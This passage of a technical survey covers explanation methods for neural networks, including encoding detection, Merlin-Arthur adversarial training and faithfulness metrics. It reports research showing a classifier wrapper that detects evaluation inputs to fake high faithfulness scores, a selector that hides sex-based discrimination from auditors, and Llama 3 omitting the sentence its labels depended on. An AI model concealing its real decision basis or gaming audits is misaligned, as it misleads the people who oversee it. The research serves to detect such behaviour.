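1. The network reads the input and produces two outputs, its decision and a number between 0 and 1 for every feature.
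2. The features whose number is at least 0.5 form the subset.
3. The method replaces the other features and runs the result through the same network.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the total loss.

The total is

prediction loss + λ·(faithfulness loss) + ξ·(size loss)

The prediction loss compares the decision on the complete input with the correct label. The faithfulness loss compares the output on the masked input with the network's first decision, even if that decision was wrong. The size loss is the sum of the numbers from step 1. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and found ξ by trial.

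Suppose the toy classifier converts a score of 1 into a 62% probability of "yes" and a score of 4 into 97%. With zeros as the fill, {1} already gives a "yes". But adding feature 2 lowers the faithfulness loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability, from 0.47 to 0.03. If each kept feature adds a penalty of ξ, {1, 2} has a lower total loss than {1} whenever ξ is below 0.44. Training can therefore produce subsets that are larger than necessary, because the faithfulness loss keeps falling as confidence rises, even when the subset is already sufficient for the decision.

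Step 3 depends on which kind of sufficiency the user wants. Baseline masking sets the withheld features to fixed values, probabilistic masking sets them to random values, and robust masking runs ten steps of an adversarial attack on them.

The faithfulness loss can fall because the network chooses better features, or because the classifier becomes harder to change. Robust masking closely resembles adversarial training, a standard way to make networks resist attacks, except that it doesn't change the selected features. If the classifier becomes resistant enough, almost any subset will pass. This seems to have partly happened on ImageNet. When Bassan and colleagues trained with random changes of up to 0.12 instead of attacks, the network kept 0.07% of the pixels, and its decision still held for 80% of the images.

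### Comparison with the search methods

Bassan and colleagues compared networks trained with robust masking against three search methods applied to ordinary networks. "Held" is the share of subsets that survived an attack of up to 0.12 per withheld pixel:

| Method | CIFAR-10: kept | Held | Time | ImageNet: kept | Held | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.9% | 86.5% | 0.8 s | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 s |
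| SIS | 0.9% | 84.6% | 195 s | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 s |
| Gradient search | 60.7% | 92.4% | 15 s | 79.0% | 90.9% | 267 s |
| Sufficient subset training | 13.0% | 90.4% | 0.00001 s | 0.46% | 80.9% | 0.0001 s |

The trained network is at least tens of thousands of times faster, but no method is best on both size and faithfulness across datasets. On ImageNet, SIS found subsets a third as large as the trained network's, but they held slightly less often. Anchors' subsets held more often but were 44 times as large. The trained network did best on both measures only on MNIST, where it kept 1.4% of the pixels and 99.3% of the subsets held. The networks also differ, so some of the gap may reflect how easily each network changes its decision rather than how well each method chooses pixels.

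On IMDB, with mask tokens replacing the removed words, the trained network kept 29% of the words and preserved the classifier's decision 98.1% of the time. SIS did about as well, keeping 23% of the words and preserving the decision 97.9% of the time, but it took 15 seconds per review. The trained network's advantage was much clearer in judging whether one sentence follows from another. It kept 39% of the words and preserved the decision 95.9% of the time, while SIS kept 13% and preserved it 49.3% of the time.

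Raising the setting ξ makes the subsets smaller but less often faithful. As ξ approaches zero, the subsets come to contain about half of the input. Bassan and colleagues explain that the numbers for each feature then stay close to their random starting values, about half of which exceed the 0.5 threshold.

A subset of about that size is therefore a warning sign. Random fills from the full range of values produced such subsets on CIFAR-10 and on both text tasks. The CIFAR-10 subsets rarely held, so that network may have learned almost nothing about which pixels to select. There is less reason to suspect this on the text tasks, where the subsets held about 95% of the time and included sensible phrases.

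### Paying in training or per explanation

Each training step needs a second run of the network, and robust masking adds an attack. The extra hours are worth spending if there are enough inputs to explain. Dividing the additional training time by the time that SIS takes per input gives a rough break-even point:

| Data | Ordinary training | Sufficient subset training | Inputs needed to break even with SIS |
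|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20.6 hours | 79.7 hours | about 810 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 minutes | 53 minutes | 14 |
| IMDB, mask tokens | 83 minutes | 162 minutes | about 320 |

Anchors takes less than a second per image on CIFAR-10, so training a model to output its evidence saves time over Anchors only after more than 3,000 images. Finding a good ξ adds to the total training time, since every value tried requires another training run. Bassan and colleagues considered seven values for images.

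Training a model to output its evidence can also lower its accuracy, which affects everyone who relies on its decisions, including those who never ask for an explanation. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet, 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and less than one on each of the two text tasks, but rose slightly on MNIST.

The trained network is also a different model from the original, so the subsets it outputs don't explain the original's decisions, even if the network began as a copy. L2X and VIBI leave the original model unchanged, but an auditor has to run that model on each subset to confirm that the subset is sufficient.

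The same check is worthwhile for a network that outputs its own subsets, because training doesn't guarantee that each subset accounts for the decision. On ImageNet, about one in five subsets failed. Since a trained network produces subsets almost instantly, one could attack each subset and use a slower search only for those that fail.

### Predicting the next step in a business process

Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, applied the method to logs of loan applications and IT support requests. The network reads the events in a case so far, with their times, and predicts what will happen next. The researchers tested each subset by filling the withheld features with random values. They gave Anchors ten minutes per explanation and counted a timeout as a failure:

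| Event log | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, self-explaining network | Sufficient, Anchors | Sufficient, self-explaining network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT help desk | 66.9% | 73.0% | 15.7% | 73.7% |
| Loan applications | 77.9% | 77.1% | 4.2% | 63.5% |
| IT incidents | 69.2% | 68.9% | 2.2% | 60.6% |
| Loan offers | 75.5% | 71.4% | 8.8% | 80.8% |

The self-explaining network took at most a few thousandths of a second, while Anchors averaged between 18 and 291 seconds. The self-explaining network's higher accuracy on the help desk log may come from tuning, because the researchers tried several learning rates for it and used a fixed one for the ordinary network.

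These results are for small values of ξ. When the researchers also allowed larger values, accuracy on the help desk log rose to 79.9%, but only 41.4% of the subsets were sufficient. Those subsets contained 16 features on average. The method always keeps the position number of every event, and the input has room for 15 events, so the network itself selected about one feature per case.

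## Detecting selections that encode the answer

The selector in a select-then-predict model reads the whole input, so it can work out the answer and pass it on through its choice of features. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of photographs of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither is evidence for either class. But if the selector shows only the sea for boats and only the sky for islands, the predictor learns that sea means "boat" and sky means "island". The predictor then classifies the photographs correctly from patches that contain no evidence of the class.

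Researchers call it encoding when the choice of features tells the predictor the class. Accuracy can't reveal encoding, because the predictor does decide from the selected features alone. *Have We Learned to Explain?* reports that when L2X was limited to selecting one pixel per handwritten digit, its predictor still reached 96.0% accuracy. A pixel's position can distinguish the ten digits even though its value can't, since an image has 784 positions and the code needs only ten. The paper also proves that joint training rewards such codes. If the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and every selected feature adds to the loss, the best strategy is to select at most one feature per input.

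A code can also start by accident. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found a beer review for which the selector kept only a full stop, and the predictor correctly output "positive". Full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if an untrained selector happens to pick them slightly more often in positive ones, the predictor learns to treat them as a positive sign. Because this improves the predictions, training then makes the selector pick full stops in positive reviews even more often.

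In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each text, whatever the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to false correlations that the selection introduced, but memorisation explains it at least as well, because the selector wasn't trained to convey the label and the high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews. Testing on new data would not expose a code like the one for boats and islands, because the selector would apply the code to new inputs too and accuracy would stay high.

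### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding by comparing two probabilities. Let v be the set of selected features, a their values, and y the label. The selections encode if, for some v and a that occur with positive probability,

P(y | x_v = a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The right side uses only the values of the selected features, while the left side also uses the fact that the selector chose them. If the two differ, the choice itself carries information about the label. The label y can be the true class or the output of the model being explained.

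In the toy classifier from the first section, with every combination of 0s and 1s equally likely, feature 4 has weight zero, so the probability of "yes" is 62.5% whatever feature 4's value is. A selector could show feature 4 whenever the decision is "yes" and feature 3 whenever it is "no". Anyone who knew this rule could be certain of a "yes" on seeing feature 4, so the selections would encode the answer. A selector that always shows feature 1 can't encode the answer, because its choice is the same whatever the decision.

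By this definition, a subset with worst-case sufficiency over all possible values can't encode the model's decision. Its values already determine the decision, so knowing which part of the input was selected adds no information about it. Selections that haven't been proved sufficient in this sense may encode the decision, and these include nearly all selections made by trained selectors.

Puli and colleagues describe three ways in which selections encode:

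- By position. A selector shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither is a symptom of anything.
- By prediction. In a review that reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", the selector uses "not great" to identify the review as negative. It then shows "terrible", which signals a negative review more strongly on its own but describes the day.
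- By hiding a feature that determines which other features matter. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin (a marker of heart damage) means that a heart scan is informative, and a normal level means that a chest X-ray is. A selector that shows the relevant image but not the troponin level conceals why that image was relevant.

The third kind is the hardest to notice because the selected features are real evidence. Puli and colleagues illustrate it with three features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label matches feature 1 in 90% of cases when feature 3 is 1, and matches feature 2 in 90% of cases when feature 3 is 0. Suppose the selector shows whichever of features 1 and 2 is relevant and hides feature 3. Given only that feature 1 equals 1, the label is 1 with a probability of 70%, because feature 1 is irrelevant half the time. Knowing that the selector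 chose feature 1 raises the probability to 90%.

### Testing with a separate evaluator

Detecting a selection that encodes the answer requires a model that has had no chance to learn the code. The original classifier meets this condition, but it was not trained on inputs with gaps. Retraining a model on the selected features solves that problem but allows the new model to learn the code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* introduces EVAL-X, an evaluator that avoids both problems. EVAL-X is trained to predict the label from inputs in which each feature is hidden with a probability of one half, regardless of the input. It therefore learns to handle gaps, but their positions during training carry no information about the label. One then measures its accuracy on the features the selector chose.

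REAL-X, a method from the same paper, uses this kind of training to produce explanations. It trains the predictor on random gaps and trains the selector to choose features from which that predictor does well. The selector gains nothing from inventing a code, because the predictor's training ignores the selector's choices. The paper compares REAL-X with L2X, with another jointly trained method called INVASE, and with BASE-X, a version of REAL-X that trains both parts together. These are the results for handwritten digits:

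| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X is the most informative, since they differ mainly in whether the predictor learns from the selector's choices. On chest X-rays that showed either a normal or an enlarged heart, the accuracy of the three jointly trained methods fell to between 52% and 54%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. The ranking measures plausibility, but here it is consistent with the evaluator's results.

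The evaluator may score small selections too low. It was trained on 784-pixel images with each pixel hidden with probability one half, which leaves about 392 pixels visible and almost never just one. L2X's single-pixel selections were therefore unfamiliar inputs, which may have lowered L2X's score. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because the value of one pixel could not have supported 96% accuracy. But for methods that keep a few dozen pixels, the evaluator could give a low score to a selection that doesn't encode the answer, simply because it is small.

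### Penalising the code

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a test. A weak detector never gives its best possible score to selections that encode. A strong detector scores every selection method that encodes below every one that doesn't. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one, and the example with three features shows why. The score below is the average logarithm of the probability that a perfect evaluator would give to the true label, so higher is better and a coin flip scores −0.69:

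| What the selector shows | Evaluator's score | Information in the choice | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 3 and the feature it makes relevant | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only the relevant feature (encodes) | −0.44 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Always feature 1 | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always feature 3 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The best selection doesn't encode the answer, but if the selector may show only one feature, the evaluator scores an encoding selection highest. A strict size limit therefore encourages encoding, even when the predictor can't learn a code. Puli and colleagues confirmed this with REAL-X, using pictures of cats and dogs divided into four patches. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it hid the patch that determined which animal counted toward the label, for every image in the dataset.

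Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the evaluator's score. The penalty is α times the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the values of the selected features. It is zero exactly when the selections don't encode. With their value of α = 20, the score of the encoding selector in the table drops from −0.44 to −2.48. They prove that a large enough α makes the test a strong detector. They also prove that when the two labels are equally common, no selection without encoding can score below −0.69, the coin flip's score, so a lower score is a warning of encoding even if one knows nothing about how the selector works.

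On the pictures of cats and dogs, all three kinds of encoding scored below −0.69, while a selector that always showed the same patch scored −0.61. The proofs assume exact probabilities, but in practice trained models estimate them. Multiplying the information by 20 also multiplies any error in estimating it, so a selection that does not encode the answer can fail the test because of a poor estimate.

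Puli and colleagues also applied the test to the language model Llama 3. They prompted it to label film reviews and select every word it had relied on for each label. Every review used one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. In more than 70% of the reviews, the model selected the adjective that described the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective that was, so a reader who saw only the adjective would wrongly conclude that nothing else in the review mattered. The selections scored −2.78.

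### Training against an adversary

Another remedy is to make codes fail during training. Wäldchen and colleagues train three networks: Merlin selects features that help the predictor, Morgana selects features that mislead it, and Arthur is the predictor. Arthur can answer "don't know", and its input doesn't indicate which selector chose the features. The names come from interactive proofs, in which a verifier must accept true claims and reject false ones, regardless of who presents them.

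In the example of boats and islands, training could go like this:

1. The helper shows sea for boats and sky for islands, and the predictor learns the code.
2. The adversary shows the sky from a photograph of a boat, and the predictor answers "island".
3. The predictor learns to avoid this mistake by answering "don't know" whenever it receives only sea or only sky.
4. The helper's code no longer produces correct answers, so the helper learns to show something that appears in only one class, such as the boat.

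Two losses drive this process:

helper's loss = −log P(correct class | helper's features)

adversary's loss = −log [P(correct class | adversary's features) + P("don't know" | adversary's features)]

The helper minimises its loss, and the adversary maximises its own. The predictor minimises (1 − γ) times the helper's loss plus γ times the adversary's. At γ = 0, the adversary has no effect. Wäldchen and colleagues generally set γ above 0.5 to make the predictor hard to mislead.

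Liu and colleagues use an adversary without a "don't know" option. It looks for parts of a review that make the predictor output the wrong class, such as a full stop in a negative review. They then train the predictor to give each class a probability of 50% on those parts.

The adversary might select genuine praise from a mixed review that is negative overall, and so teach the predictor to ignore that praise. Liu and colleagues show that this damage is limited. If the same words of praise appear as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, training pushes the predictor towards 100% "positive" when the helper selects them and towards 50% when the adversary does, so it settles at 75%. This figure gets closer to 100% as the praise becomes rarer in negative reviews.

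Without this correction, the adversary reversed the predictor's output on most of the beer reviews. This is better evidence of learned codes than the experiment with random fragments. With the correction, the adversary's success rate fell to about 50%. The selected words were also closer to those marked by people than the basic method's selections were in all nine comparisons. The largest gain was for reviews of a beer's appearance with 10% of the text selected, where the F1 score rose from 48.8 to 57.8.

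### A lower bound on precision

Wäldchen and colleagues go further and prove a limit on how uninformative the helper's features can be. They measure informativeness by precision. For a selected set of features, this is the share of all inputs containing the same features that belong to the same class as the original input. Sea has a precision of 50% in the boat example. The bound concerns the helper's average precision over all inputs, and it uses four quantities:

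- Completeness is the share of inputs that the predictor classifies correctly from the helper's features, in whichever class this share is lower. Let it be 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness is the share of inputs on which the adversary fails to produce the wrong class, again in the worse class. A "don't know" counts as a failure for the adversary. Let soundness be 1 − ε_s.
- The relative success rate, α, compares the two selectors. For each class, take the features with which the helper gets the predictor to output that class. Among inputs of the other class that contain such a feature, find how often the adversary produces the same output. Divide this by the helper's rate on inputs of the class itself that contain such a feature, and take the lower of the two results.
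- Asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures whether features that are spread over many inputs in one class are packed into a few inputs in the other.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the fourth quantity with two classes of seven pictures each. Class A has six pictures with one fish each, all different, and one picture with six different fruits. Class B has six pictures with one of those fruits each, and one picture with all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 50%. The helper can still show a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, which works for six of the seven pictures in each class. The adversary can exploit this only in the two pictures that show six objects. Completeness and soundness are therefore both high, at 6/7, even though the features contain no evidence about the class.

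To compute κ, take any group of features F, such as all the fish. Consider only inputs that contain something from F, and for each feature divide

P(input contains the feature | other class) by P(input contains the feature | this class)

The highest ratio among each input's features is averaged over the inputs of the class, and the class and the group F are chosen to make this average as large as possible. Among pictures with fish, a given fish has probability 1 of appearing in class B, which has only one such picture, and probability 1/6 in class A, where it appears in one of six. The ratio is therefore 1 divided by 1/6, or 6.

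If B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one, the theorem states that

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B)

Suppose both error rates are 5% and the other factors are 1. The last term is 0.05/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.05, so precision is at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If κ is 6 instead, the last term becomes 0.30/(0.95 + 0.30) = 0.24, and the bound falls to 0.71. For two equally common classes, these bounds guarantee 0.53 and 0.13 bits of information about the class, respectively, out of a possible 1 bit.

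In the fish and fruit example, the bound is 0.36, which is below the true precision of 0.50. Setting the correlation factor κ to 1 would give 0.71, which is too high, so the factor can't be left out. But Wäldchen and colleagues have no way to measure κ on realistic data. They prove that it can't exceed the number of different features an input contains, but if any set of pixels counts as a feature, that number grows exponentially with the size of the image, so the limit is too loose to be useful. They assume that κ and α are both small constants, and conjecture that even when a dataset contains a group of features with a high κ, the helper would have trouble finding that group.

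They tested the assumption on two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. The bound with both factors set to 1 was always below the measured precision. It was close for large masks and much too low for very small ones, partly because the predictor tended to fail on one of the two classes. The close match for large masks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the more pixels a mask keeps, the fewer other images contain the same pixels, and a selection that matches only its own image has a precision of 100% by definition. Agreement at intermediate sizes is more convincing. For example, a selection from one 4 matched 13 images, all of them 4s.

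### Hiding "sex" in census data

Wäldchen and colleagues also tested whether someone could use a code to hide discrimination. They trained a classifier on census records to accept men and reject women. The helper could show the predictor only one of 12 features, and a penalty β discouraged it from showing "sex".

| Adversary in training | Penalty β | Feature shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | Sex | Discriminates openly |
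| No | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Discriminates, with "sex" hidden |
| Yes | 3.5 | Sex | Discriminates openly |
| Yes | 10 | Other features | Accuracy falls to 0.45 |

To an auditor, the decisions in the second row would appear to depend on education and working hours. The values of those features didn't matter, because the predictor needed only the identity of the feature it received. With the adversary, this code no longer worked. The helper either revealed "sex" or left the predictor slightly less accurate than a coin flip, which ended the discrimination.

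The adversary prevents the helper from using codes, but it doesn't prevent the use of proxies. Wäldchen and colleagues had removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the records because they correlate strongly with sex. With those columns included, the helper could convey "sex" through their values. Because the values are informative, this isn't encoding, and the adversary cannot exploit them. An auditor would still see the proxy in the explanation and would have to judge whether using it was discriminatory.

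Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require hiring software to have high completeness and soundness, and that auditors could check soundness with their own adversary. For a table like this one, an auditor could even try all 3,432 ways to choose 7 of the 14 columns in the full census data. For images, the auditor's adversary would have to be about as good at finding features as the company's helper.

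### From pixels to concepts

The original bound covers only two classes and was tested only on small datasets. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to many classes and larger photographs. An existing model, which stays fixed, first converts each image into scores for concepts such as objects or materials. The helper and the adversary then choose concepts instead of pixels, 32 per photograph. The theory treats each class as a separate choice between that class and any other.

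The table compares the method with the same game played on pixels and with ResNet, an ordinary image network without explanations:

| Images | ResNet accuracy | Completeness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, pixels | Soundness, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% | 83.3% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1% | 67.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% | 75.4% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
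| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7% | 97.6% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

(Completeness here is the share of all test images classified correctly from the helper's features. COCOLogic sorts photographs by logical rules about their contents, and CLEVR-Hans contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects.)

The pixel version has high soundness even where its completeness is very low. A predictor that always answered "don't know" would have perfect soundness, so neither number is useful without the other. Part of the improvement on photographs probably comes from the concept scores, which Turan and colleagues take from CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned images. An ordinary classifier that used similar concept scores, without a helper or adversary, reached 79.3% on CIFAR-100 and 69.0% on ImageNet, where it did better than their method.

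Any guarantee now applies to concepts. The model that produces the concept scores reads the whole image, so an explanation listing "cup" and "handle" doesn't identify which pixels were enough for the decision. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α generally can't be estimated from data, and they use the bound only as motivation. Measuring precision directly would require the same concept values to recur in different images, which doesn't happen with CLIP's finely graded scores.

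They also tested whether the adversary prevents the predictor from relying on shortcuts, such as a colour that occurs with only one class in the training images. When every training image in CLEVR-Hans3 contained the shortcut, the predictor's accuracy fell by 5.2 points on test images without it, compared with 3.7 points for the ordinary classifier on the same concepts. When 5% of the training images were free of the shortcut, the predictor's accuracy fell by 0.7 points and the ordinary classifier's by 2.3. An adversary that only selects parts of images can't expose a correlation that holds in all of them, but it seems to help the predictor make better use of a few counterexamples.

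### Training language models to reject missing evidence

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions from documents that a search system supplies. The model plays the predictor and can answer "Reject". The two selectors need no training. A program hides each sentence of the document in turn and records how the model's probabilities change. The helper then hides the 60% of sentences whose removal leaves the correct answer most likely, and the adversary hides the 60% whose removal makes a wrong answer most likely. The model learns to answer from the helper's version of the document, and to answer correctly or reject when given the adversary's version.

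The effect was largest on HotpotQA, where every question has an answer in its documents. Before training, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had a soundness of 35%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 26%, presumably because the model saw only questions it should answer. Training with the helper and adversary raised soundness to 90%. Accuracy on complete documents was 83%, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. But on TriviaQA, the soundness of Qwen3 4B fell from 91% to 85% with this method.

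In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu, one of the researchers, later described a test on case files for a German hydrogen pipeline. The model had to decide whether the facts in the file met a legal condition, and in 22 of 100 items the file didn't contain the answer. A model with 30 billion parameters recognised that the answer was missing in 20 of these 22 items after training with the adversary, and in 11 after training on the same data without it. Each model answered each item only once, so the numbers could change on a second run, but a difference of nine items out of 22 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

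Deiseroth and colleagues also use the precision bound to calculate how much of the information in an answer provably came from the document. For questions the model answers correctly, they get at least 0.29 bits out of 1 in every setting. The calculation sets κ and α to 1. They defend this by arguing that a strong correlation is unlikely in varied text and that their adversary is at least as powerful as their helper, but they measure neither factor.

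A weak adversary makes soundness look better than it is, so the resulting number can be too optimistic. Parcalabescu maintains that a weak adversary only makes the number too pessimistic, but that is true of a weak helper, which lowers completeness. Suppose a strong adversary could mislead the model on 20% of inputs, but the one in use succeeds on only 5%, so that α is about 0.25. With a completeness error of 5%, the formula gives a precision guarantee of 0.90 when α is set to 1, but only 0.78 with the correct α. Parcalabescu reports that the sentence rankings agreed closely with an exhaustive search over all possible selections, which makes an error of this size less likely. For documents too long to search exhaustively, the strength of the adversary remains an assumption.

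## Scoring faithfulness

Even when a subset doesn't encode the answer, an auditor still has to judge whether its features are the ones the model used. Nobody can measure this faithfulness directly, so researchers alter the input and compute a score from how the output changes, though a method can score well for reasons other than faithfulness.

### Keeping the subset and removing it

The two most common scores for text come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark that Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, examine closely. Let s be the model's score for its original decision, x the full input, x_R the input with only the subset R kept, and x_∖R the input with R removed. Then

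sufficiency = s(x) − s(x_R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x_∖R)

Sufficiency is the score lost when only the subset remains, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the score lost when the subset is removed, so higher is better. (Some papers, including this one, reverse the sign of sufficiency.) ERASER uses the probability of the predicted class as s, but the arithmetic is easier with the toy classifier's raw score of 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 1x₃ + 0x₄ − 3. With 0 as the fill, the results are:

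| Subset | Score when kept | Sufficiency | Score when removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 7 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 0 | −3 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 0 | −3 | 8 |

The complete input gets the best possible result on both scores, while {1}, the smallest sufficient subset, does poorly on both. Its sufficiency is poor because the formula measures lost points, even though the decision is still "yes". Its comprehensiveness is poor because features 2 and 3 can produce a "yes" without it. When both scores use the same fill, a subset's comprehensiveness equals the sufficiency of the features outside it, so low comprehensiveness may mean only that the input contains a second sufficient subset.

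Comparing subsets of equal size removes the advantage that larger subsets have. ERASER also defines a version of each score averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

A harder problem is that both scores depend on how the model treats texts with gaps, which it may never encounter in ordinary use. Hsia and colleagues exploited this by wrapping a film review classifier in a program that detects whether its input is a full review, only the explanation, or a review without the explanation. The program passes full reviews to the original classifier. It gives the predicted label a probability of 1 when it receives only the explanation, and 0 when the explanation has been removed. If the classifier gave that label a probability of 0.7 for the full review and 0.4 without the explanation, the wrapper raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7.

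The wrapper raised average comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention weights, without changing the classifier's accuracy on full reviews. For randomly chosen words, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the wrapper. Hsia and colleagues conclude that these scores are unsuitable for guiding research. Their experiment shows that someone who controls the model can fake a good score, which matters if a company supplies the model for its own audit, but it doesn't show that scores are meaningless for a model that nobody has manipulated. Hsia and colleagues also describe two schemes that encode the answer and still get optimal scores from EVAL-X, the evaluator designed to detect encoding.

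### Insertion and deletion curves

Many explanation methods rank all the features instead of choosing a subset. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input, restores the features from most to least important, and averages the model's score over the steps. The deletion test starts from the full input and removes the features in the same order. For d features,

insertion = (1/d) × the sum of s(input with only the top i features), for i = 1 to d

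deletion = (1/d) × the sum of s(input without the top i features), for i = 1 to d

A good ranking should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Here are three rankings of the toy's features:

| Ranking | Scores during insertion | Average | Scores during deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 5, 5 | 3.75 | 1, −2, −3, −3 | −1.75 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 0, 1, 5, 5 | 2.75 | 2, 1, −3, −3 | −0.75 |
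| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 4, 5 | 2.75 | 1, 1, −2, −3 | −0.75 |

Both tests give the second and third rankings the same score, even though the second begins with a sufficient subset, {2, 3}, and the third puts feature 4, which has zero weight, in second place.

Using one ranking for every size also requires the best subset of each size to contain the best smaller one. This is not true of the classifier from the section on greedy search, which adds three points for features 1 and 2 together and one point each for features 3, 4 and 5. The best single feature is 3, 4 or 5, but the best pair is {1, 2}, so no single ranking gives the best subset at both sizes.

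The fill-in rule can decide the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran the deletion test on a network that classifies breast scans as malignant, benign or without a lesion. They tried three fixed fills and a fourth option, attention masking, which makes the network skip the removed patches entirely. These are the results for a random ranking and three of the methods, with lower scores better:

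| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black, every method scored almost the same as chance. "Black" was a value far below any in the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think that such strange inputs disrupted the network whichever patches were replaced. They say the same of fixed fills in general, but their figures show a clear gap between Grad-CAM and chance with the other two fills. Without the random row, a reader could have mistaken the tiny differences in the first column for a real ranking of methods.

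Removing randomly chosen words can even lower a classifier's confidence more than removing the words an explanation method ranks highest. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this "random dominance" and give the example of a network that looks for security flaws in program code. For each of two explanation methods, removing the 20% of words it ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by 72%, while removing a random 20% lowered it by 88%. Scattered gaps probably damage the code more than a few concentrated ones, so the test partly measures that damage.

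One can also train a method to do well on these curves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this openly with Ra-NEM, a network that ranks the pixels of an image. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, fills the rest with black, blur or noise, and adjusts the ranking to raise the probability of the original class. Averaged over four image classifiers, insertion minus deletion was 0.494 for Ra-NEM and 0.422 for RISE, a method that tests many random masks.

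As with Greedy-AS, a win on the measure a method was built for is weak evidence of faithfulness. On one classifier, Ra-NEM's lead over RISE was 0.199 when the removed pixels were filled with black, but 0.063 when they were blurred. Ra-NEM also needed to black out fewer pixels to change a decision (17% against 24% on ResNet50), but that test is close to what the training rewards. Randomising the classifier's weights was a more independent check. The new rankings had a correlation of only 0.05 with the old ones, so Ra-NEM does depend on what the classifier has learned. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes the general danger that a score may be valid for the methods that existed when researchers checked it, but lose its validity as new methods are designed to optimise it.

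### Telling a tight mask from an oversized one

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, show that the curves barely register how much an explanation highlights. They compared two masks for the same image of a handwritten digit on a noisy background. Both preserved the correct prediction, but one covered about a quarter of the image and the other covered most of it:

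| Mask | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Base score | Share of image | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0.981 | 0.140 | 0.864 | 0.247 | 0.617 |
| Oversized | 0.986 | 0.118 | 0.868 | 0.887 | −0.019 |

The oversized mask did slightly better on both curves. When Singh and colleagues instead removed a fixed percentage of pixels at each step, the two masks tied exactly. That version depends only on the order of the pixels, so it doesn't measure where the explanation ends.

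The last three columns belong to the score they propose instead, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI). It uses a threshold to divide the image into highlighted pixels and the rest:

MSI = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)] − share of the image highlighted

- A is the accuracy when only the highlighted pixels remain.
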